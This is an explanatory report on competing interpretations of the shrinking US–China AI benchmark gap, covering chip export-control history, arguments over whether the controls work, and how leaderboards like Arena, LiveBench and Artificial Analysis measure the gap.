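# Rival readings of narrowing US–China benchmark gaps in AI models

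## Chip controls, Chinese models and how AI is tested

The US–China benchmark gap is the difference in score between the best American and the best Chinese AI models on standard tests. On many public tests it has become small, in the same years that the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Some people take the small gap as proof that the restrictions are failing. Others think Chinese developers have matched what is easy to copy but still trail on work that needs a lot of computing power. The restrictions have also changed nearly every year, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening, which makes their effect harder to judge.

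### What the chip rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, sets the rules. It issued its first broad rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it the most expansive export control action in decades. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, BIS wanted to keep China from buying certain high-end chips with military potential, building supercomputers and making its own advanced chips. The rule covered two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. These were the A100 and the H100, both made by the American company Nvidia. The rule also covered American tools for making such chips.

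Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits. The 2022 thresholds depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbors, so Nvidia slowed that link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek's early success was therefore partly due to hardware that the first version of the rules allowed.

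BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The new rules rated a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and by its performance density, which is TPP relative to the chip's size. Slowing a chip's link no longer exempted it, and the A800 and H800 now needed a license. Sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China also needed one, a requirement that *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, dates to November 2023. Nvidia then announced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fast memory but fewer processing cores, which suits running a finished model better than training a new one.

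In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the new country-wide limits on selling this memory to China. The limits also matter for China's own chip industry, because chips such as Huawei's Ascend series depend on it. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers and capped how much computing power most of them could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

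US chip export policy has gone back and forth under Trump. In spring 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The Congressional Research Service reports that by August BIS had approved H20 sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. Beijing reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying the chip and pushed them toward domestic ones, according to an AFP chronology in Malay Mail (2025). On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably better chip, in exchange for a 25% fee. The offer excluded Nvidia's best products, the Blackwell series and the forthcoming Rubin processors.

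BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into law in January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licenses for Chinese buyers, but it would now decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so it is unclear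 how many chips Chinese companies have received.

The most recent change covers advanced chips in third countries, which Chinese companies can rent and use over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 would, BIS said, stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center supplying "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, counting linked data centers as one. At the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, that is about 570 chips, a small installation by the standards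 of AI training.

Data centers that already supply Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, though buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS says in the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it aims to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable.

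### Where computing power matters

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Training takes the largest single block of it. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data. The compute required grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both takes about four times as much. A large training run also spreads over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, which is why the speed of the link between chips was a factor in the 2022 rule.

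Before a large training run, researchers test changes to the model's design, data and training method in smaller runs, many of which lead nowhere. Outsiders rarely see what these experiments cost. A follower can cut this part of the spending most easily, because a laboratory that already knows an idea works need not pay for all the failed alternatives.

Running a trained model (inference) takes compute for every answer. Recent models use more because they write out long chains of reasoning before they reply and increasingly work on tasks that take many steps. Test scores also depend on how much compute a model can use. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting. For each test in which the model had to act over several steps, CAISI fixed a budget of tokens, the word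 fragments that models read and write. The model could well have scored lower with a smaller budget.

Chip controls may affect training, testing and serving models differently. The H20, for example, is weak for training but useful for inference. A developer also needs few chips to test one model, even if it lacks the thousands more needed to serve that model to a large public.

### The developers and their models

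The leading American AI developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI also build models near the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date.

DeepSeek is the best known of the Chinese developers. Its R1 model of January 2025 cost less to use than similar American ones, and its release shook stock markets around the world, as an Associated Press survey recalls in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and another start-up, Z.ai, makes the GLM series. The technology company Alibaba has its own family, called Qwen. Six releases matter most for the comparison with American models:

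| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 2026 |

All six came out before the rule on overseas data centers took effect, so their release scores cannot reflect it. Rankings also go out of date within weeks. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. ABC News reported that by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Any measured gap between countries therefore depends on which models are compared and when.

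Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. The leading American models are mostly closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's service or a partner's. Comparisons of open and closed models therefore overlap heavily with comparisons of Chinese and American models, but they are not the same, and some of the best-known measurements of a "lag" compare open models with closed ones.

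### How the tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The simplest kind is a list of questions with known answers, such as GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences. A program compares the model's answers with the key, and the score is the percentage correct. Static tests like this are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and they measure what a model knows and how well it reasons within a single reply.

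An agent test gives the model a job and the tools to do it. The model might receive a folder of program code and a command line. It issues a command, software around the model runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. This continues until the model marks the job as finished or uses up its budget. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. Another CAISI test draws on 285 hard computer security exercises. An early mistake in such a task can spoil everything after it, so the model has to detect errors and recover from them, which static questions seldom require.

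Agent scores are harder to compare across testers because the surrounding software, the instructions and the budget all affect the result. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for this reason. A difference of a few points between two models means little if different testers scored them.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and their scores bunch together however much the models differ. The four models in CAISI's comparison, including a small, cheap version of an OpenAI model, all scored between 87% and 96% on GPQA-Diamond, so even a much stronger model could score only a few points higher.

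Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because people post benchmark questions on the web and developers collect training data there. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it can solve new problems. Testers guard against this with held-out tests, such as PortBench, whose tasks they keep from developers. Held-out tasks are not always completely secret, however. The organization behind ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, calls one of its puzzle sets "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen it.

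One advantage of open weights is that testers don't need to send their questions to the developer. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips of its own choosing, whereas testers of a closed model usually have to send their questions through a service run by the developer or its partner.

Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, raises a different problem. The stronger model's developer used far more compute to make those outputs possible. A distilled model's score can be genuine, with no test questions in its training data, but it is weak evidence of whether the model's developer could have reached that level alone. US officials have accused Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale.

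Two careful organizations can describe the gap very differently because there are many ways to measure it. In spring 2026, Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. That same spring, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

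## The two readings and the arguments for each

People can accept the same measurement of the gap and still disagree about chip controls. On the controls-failing reading, the narrowing gap is evidence against the controls, while on the fast-follower reading it is the result of cheap copying. Each reading has two versions, which people often conflate even though they can support opposite policies.

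### The controls-failing reading

Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The chip controls exist to keep Chinese AI well behind American AI.
2. The best Chinese models now score nearly as well as the best American ones.
3. If the controls were working, the scores would be further apart.
4. Therefore the controls are not working.

Premise 1 is imprecise, since BIS's stated aims in 2022 were narrower than it implies. But the argument depends on premise 3, which people defend for two quite different reasons.

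Some think the chips reach China anyway. The best list of leaks is in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by Lennart Heim, who supports the controls. The largest involved TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to get TSMC to make about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. Heim estimates that they gave China as much computing power as a million H100s, whereas estimates of smuggling were usually in the tens of thousands of chips. Chinese firms also stockpiled several years' worth of high-bandwidth memory, because news of the December 2024 limits had leaked that July. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out in July 2026 that Chinese companies could also easily rent GPUs abroad, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing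 Western AI labs*. BIS's November rule on data centers in third countries is aimed at such rentals.

Others think that good models can be built without the best chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and suggested that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot AI, has described the company's history this way, though such an account also helps a start-up appeal to investors. Zhang said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that Moonshot concentrated on research and efficiency because "we knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026).

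Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, states this version in its most general form. Grogan argues that the scale of pre-training, the long first stage of training, has been "decoupled" from frontier capability. Developers can now improve a model by training it further after pre-training, letting it reason for longer before it answers, or combining it with search and other tools. Grogan's main example is OpenAI, an American company, which used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If Grogan is right, developers cannot keep a lead just by paying for larger training runs.

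Grogan writes mainly about the value of AI companies, and the argument is weaker when applied to chip controls. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, takes compute, and so does long reasoning, which Grogan says shifts compute from training to inference. A lab that needs less pre-training may therefore need just as many chips, and the controls cover chips however they are used.

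A related argument is that leads in AI do not last, however a country gets them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor, cites a fall in the US–China performance gap from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri uses the figure to argue against sacrificing safety rules for speed, but it would count equally against export controls that only delay China's progress. However, the gap is measured in benchmark scores, so saturation alone can shrink it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

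The best-known critic of the controls is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters in Taipei in May 2025. His main evidence, as AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reports, was that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%. He said the controls had given local competitors "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He also said that Nvidia had lost a lot of revenue "and nothing changed", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025).

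Huang has an obvious commercial stake. A month earlier, Nvidia had announced a $5.5 billion inventory write-down because of the new license requirement (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). His evidence is also about who sells chips in China, which is a poor guide to how much compute Chinese labs have. Any effective ban on Nvidia's best products would cut Nvidia's share, so the loss would show that the controls had failed only if Chinese chips had made up the difference. In spring 2025, Heim thought it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

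It is hard to use one Chinese model as evidence both that Chinese labs are getting restricted chips and that they don't need them. If a model was trained on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, it doesn't show that a lab can manage without them. Someone who thinks the chips are leaking has a reason to enforce the export rules better, as Heim wants, while someone who thinks the chips are unnecessary has a reason to drop the rules.

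### The fast-follower reading

This argument has more steps:

1. Copying a capability costs much less than being the first to develop it.
2. Public benchmarks mostly test capabilities that leading models have already demonstrated.
3. So a follower with limited compute can reach similar scores before long.
4. Developing new capabilities, and using AI on a large scale, takes compute that Chinese labs lack.
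5. Therefore the controls can hold China back even while scores converge.

The crucial premise is number 4. Without it, the argument explains why scores converge but gives no reason to think the controls do anything.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many people that the controls had failed. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he too has a stake. Amodei notes that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. Better methods also lower the cost of any given level of quality, by his guess about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost three or four times less to train. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, was somewhat worse than those, which he counts as another factor of two. Together, the two factors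 reduce the cost about eightfold with no special breakthrough. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, roughly on trend.

Amodei also attributed R1's strong reasoning to timing. Labs had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and at that stage raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that. He expected this period to end quickly as everyone spent more. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips, and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many.

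Heim makes a different case for premise 4. In spring 2025 he predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but he did not think this would show that the controls had failed. He compared China to a company with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but cannot make many products, try out many designs or supply a large market. Heim put America's total compute at about ten times China's, and argued that the advantage would show mainly in how widely each country could use AI. Benchmarks hardly measure that, so on Heim's account they are not a good test of the controls.

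Supporters of this reading disagree about why Chinese labs trail. Many blame scarce compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by a group of AI forecasters, tentatively estimates that US sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. But it expects China to be only three to six months behind a country with five times the compute, partly because so many American companies share the chips. OpenAI, for example, has only 5–10% of the world's advanced compute. These estimates differ too much for anyone to convert compute into months with much confidence.

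CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but it similarly argued that the important question was whether China could concentrate enough of its chips in one lab.

The lag could also be what any follower would face, with or without controls. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes how this could happen. Even if a lab knew exactly how a rival's new model worked on the day it came out, it would still have to train its own. That might take three months, and the rival would move further ahead in the meantime. In practice, the follower also has to work out which methods matter. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing it.

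On this version, an eight-month lag is not evidence that the controls work, because a lag of about that size might exist without them. Someone who holds this view denies that close scores show the controls have failed, but also has no reason to credit the controls with the lag.

Epoch AI itself leans toward compute as the main cause. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a poorer lab might make up for such a difference: inventing better methods, copying them, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Richer labs also invent and copy, so only the third clearly favors the poorer lab. Epoch AI offers a weak guess, based on limited evidence, that training on outputs narrows the gap several-fold but does not close it.

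Copying might matter more than that. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months. He thought it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation by Chinese firms (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has good reason to want distillation stopped. But if Chhabra is roughly right, the size of the lead depends a good deal on who can use American models, which chip controls do not restrict.

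### Has the gap narrowed at all?

Both readings start from converging scores. Some analysts doubt that the scores show a narrowing gap. If most tests have become easy for the best models, a follower's score can approach the leader's while the follower stays as many months behind as before.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies the use of AI, complained that people were drawing quick conclusions about Kimi K3 from "fairly saturated benchmarks" without trying the model on very hard problems. He said K3 was roughly where he had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Kimi K3* and largely agrees. He notes that a preliminary result put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts in *Import AI 465* that China is closing the gap, but suspects from K3's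 brittleness that Moonshot tuned it to the benchmarks.

Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, with six months as his median guess, and that this was the shortest lag yet. But he added that the months are "denser now" because AI is advancing faster, so a shorter lag may represent as much progress as a longer one used to. He also thought Moonshot was further behind in pre-training than in the later stages of training, where copying helps more.

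Two Chinese developers have gone further and warned of a widening gap. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot warns in its K3 report that open models will fall further behind the best closed ones if their developers keep refining models of about the same size. Neither company has an obvious reason to play down Chinese models, though Moonshot was also explaining why it had built a much larger model.

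If the gap hasn't narrowed, premise 2 of the argument that the controls are failing is misleading, but that doesn't prove the controls work. One would expect a steady lag if every follower needs time to copy. One would also expect it if compute matters and the ratio of American to Chinese compute has stayed about the same, as Epoch AI tentatively thinks it has.

### How each side answers the other

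Defenders of the controls have a good answer to the arguments about smuggling and efficiency. They say that one strong model takes relatively few chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. DeepSeek was therefore not short of compute, and he denied that the controls were the main reason for its innovations. He also thought that smuggling had a limit, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade in chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion. Efficiency does not remove the advantage of having more chips either, because American labs can adopt the same methods and run them on more hardware.

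The other side's best answer is that the predicted divergence still has not happened. Amodei expected the difference in computing clusters to "grow greatly" with the next generation of chips and the cheap period for reasoning models to end quickly. A year and a half later, Moonshot released K3, only about a week after SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who expects American closed models to pull ahead, admits in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that it is surprising they had not already done so, given the differences in compute. If supporters of the controls can explain every close result as expected and always place the divergence in the future, it is hard to see what would change their minds.

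They can reply that the divergence depended on controls that have since been loosened. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the latest loosening cut the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if Chinese models catch up under the looser rules, we will learn little about the effect of the stricter ones.

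### Washington's reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the day after Chhabra gave his estimate of six to nine months. K3 beat the best American models on one coding leaderboard and came close on several others. Within days, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was gone. Its main evidence was K3's results on Arena, which ranks models through blind comparisons. The article did mention distillation, smuggled chips and the newer models that American labs were preparing. Mowshowitz thought the headline was simply wrong, and worried because similar arguments had persuaded Washington before.

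David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, responded the next day. "This is concerning," he wrote, and blamed American policy for "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he had recommended light regulation for years. In a statement he also praised Trump's "pro-export" approach. Sacks accepted that the gap had narrowed but treated it mostly as a lesson about domestic regulation.

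The following week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Stan, 2026, *White House*). This accusation can support both readings. If it is true, the controls did not stop Moonshot from getting the chips. But Moonshot's effort to get the chips and Fable's outputs would also suggest that it needed them, which would make K3 a poor example of what a lab can do without American technology. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, doubted that distillation alone could explain K3's results.

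Analysts outside government split in much the same way. The analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought K3 underscored the limits of chip controls. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that scarcity had forced Moonshot to innovate, and that a small lab could train a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one". Her last point is close to Heim's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, says that the controls limited Chinese labs' compute and that open weights let a company spread its influence when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, a competitor, likewise saw China's open releases as partly a by-product of the controls.

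According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Huang thought the United States should embrace Chinese AI and told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia stands to gain here too. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) reports that running the most capable version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia GPUs costing several million dollars. Mowshowitz rejects the related argument that the United States should respond to good Chinese models by selling China more compute. He argues that China would use it to build better models.

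Much of the policy debate then moved away from chips. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.) He says Washington must decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told him. Parts of the administration revived earlier efforts to impose a de facto ban on foreign open models, according to an Axios report that Zhang (2026) relays in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, published in the Chinese state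 newspaper Global Times. The German broadcaster DW reported that Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposed safety tests for all models, whatever their country of origin.

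## Public leaderboards and the effect of saturation

Most percentages people quote for the US–China gap come from two public rankings, Arena and LiveBench. People also frequently cite the Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi K3 came third in July 2026. The three rankings use very different tasks, and the same model can look almost level with the frontier on one and well behind on another.

### Arena and the 2.7% figure

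The 2.7% lead in Stanford's AI Index comes entirely from Arena, a website where visitors type in a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players, so beating a highly rated model counts for more than beating a weak one.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses ratings from March 2026. The top-rated American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

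That percentage means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the ranking would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The difference in points is more useful, since it predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means that, leaving ties aside, Arena's visitors would prefer the leading model about 56% of the time and the Chinese model about 44%.

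The gap on Arena had also been smaller before. In February 2025 DeepSeek R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, which is practically a tie. The gap grew over the following year by Stanford HAI's own figures, although Stanford HAI calls it "effectively closed". The lead of closed models over open-weight ones also shrank and then grew, from 174 points in May 2023 (equivalent to about 73% of the votes) to 7 points in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026.

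Arena favors models that please people in a short exchange. Voters can see whether a reply is clear or a web page looks good, but they often can't tell whether a difficult proof is correct. Once two models both handle ordinary requests well, the votes depend largely on taste. Stanford HAI used ratings that Arena had adjusted for style, which reduces the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers but doesn't help voters spot mistakes. It also cites a 2025 analysis in which Singh and colleagues argue that developers can gain an edge by testing several variants of a model on Arena and by training on data from the site.

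Kimi K3 did especially well on public leaderboards. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that within hours of its release, voters preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Front-end coding suits this kind of voting because voters can look at the finished page. In the general text ranking, Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8.

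### LiveBench and the 3% figure

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called this the lowest on record.

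The October figure comes from LiveBench, which grades models on questions, puzzles and tasks. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Bloomberg analysis, says that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4. DeepSeek ranked sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst, warned that such rankings change.

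Expressing the gap as a percentage makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena, because a LiveBench score of zero means that the model got nothing right. But one can just as well count what the models got wrong. DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and the Anthropic model 16.6, so DeepSeek had 3% fewer successes and 14% more failures.

V4.1 Flash did much worse on the Artificial Analysis index. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that it scored 40 there in September. In October two leading American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stood at 53, though Artificial Analysis may have changed its tests slightly in between. China Daily notes that some other Chinese models scored above DeepSeek on that index, so the model behind the 3% figure was the best Chinese model on only one of the two rankings.

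### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs its own set of tests on every model and takes a weighted average. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through the files of a simulated business project lasting several weeks, counts for 15% of the total. FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes the code of real open-source programs, also counts for 15%. The tests are mostly text and nearly all in English, so a model that is unusually good at Chinese gets no credit for that.

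Turning results into a single number can make large differences look small. AA-Briefcase, for example, produces a chess-like rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model with a 100-point rating lead wins about 64% of head-to-head comparisons, but that lead adds only 0.75 points to its overall index score.

A leaderboard's results also depend on how it weights its tests. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.1 of its index in June 2026, it described a broader shift toward agentic workloads. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and therefore regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general ability.

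Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on July 17 that Kimi K3 scored 57 on this version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. K3's results on individual tests were less even. It came first on a test of automating office software, with 53%. On GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks, K3 was rated 1,668 and Fable 5 was rated 1,760, so on the usual Elo scale Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons. On a test of factual knowledge, K3 got 46% right, up from 33% for its predecessor K2.6, but when it didn't answer correctly, it was more likely than K2.6 to give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer.

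The leaders soon moved ahead. By August 6, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 63. In early September, it ranked Moonshot fifth among developers, ahead of Google.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. It scored 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Willison, a software developer, wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so high relative to the frontier. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows that it still led the open-weight models on a separate Progress Index on December 3.

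| Date | Ranking | American model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Arena | o1: 1,405 | DeepSeek R1: 1,400 | 5 points (0.4%) |
| March 2026 | Arena | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview: 1,464 | 39 points (2.7%) |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 points |
| October 2026 | LiveBench | Anthropic's best: 83.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 81.1 | 2.3 points (about 3%) |
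| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 points |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Top closed models | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11–12 points |

The last row may exaggerate the change, since Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 in the meantime and some of the difference could come from the new tests. EconoTimes also compared an open-weight model with closed ones, and a closed Chinese model might do better.

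The three Artificial Analysis rows don't form a single series, because Artificial Analysis made its index harder between July and October. K3 scored 57 in July. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports a score of only 44 in October, although K3 itself had not got worse.

### The tests Moonshot chose for Kimi K3

Developers publish their own results with each release and choose which tests to include. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Judged only by these totals, K3 might seem better overall than two of the three American models.

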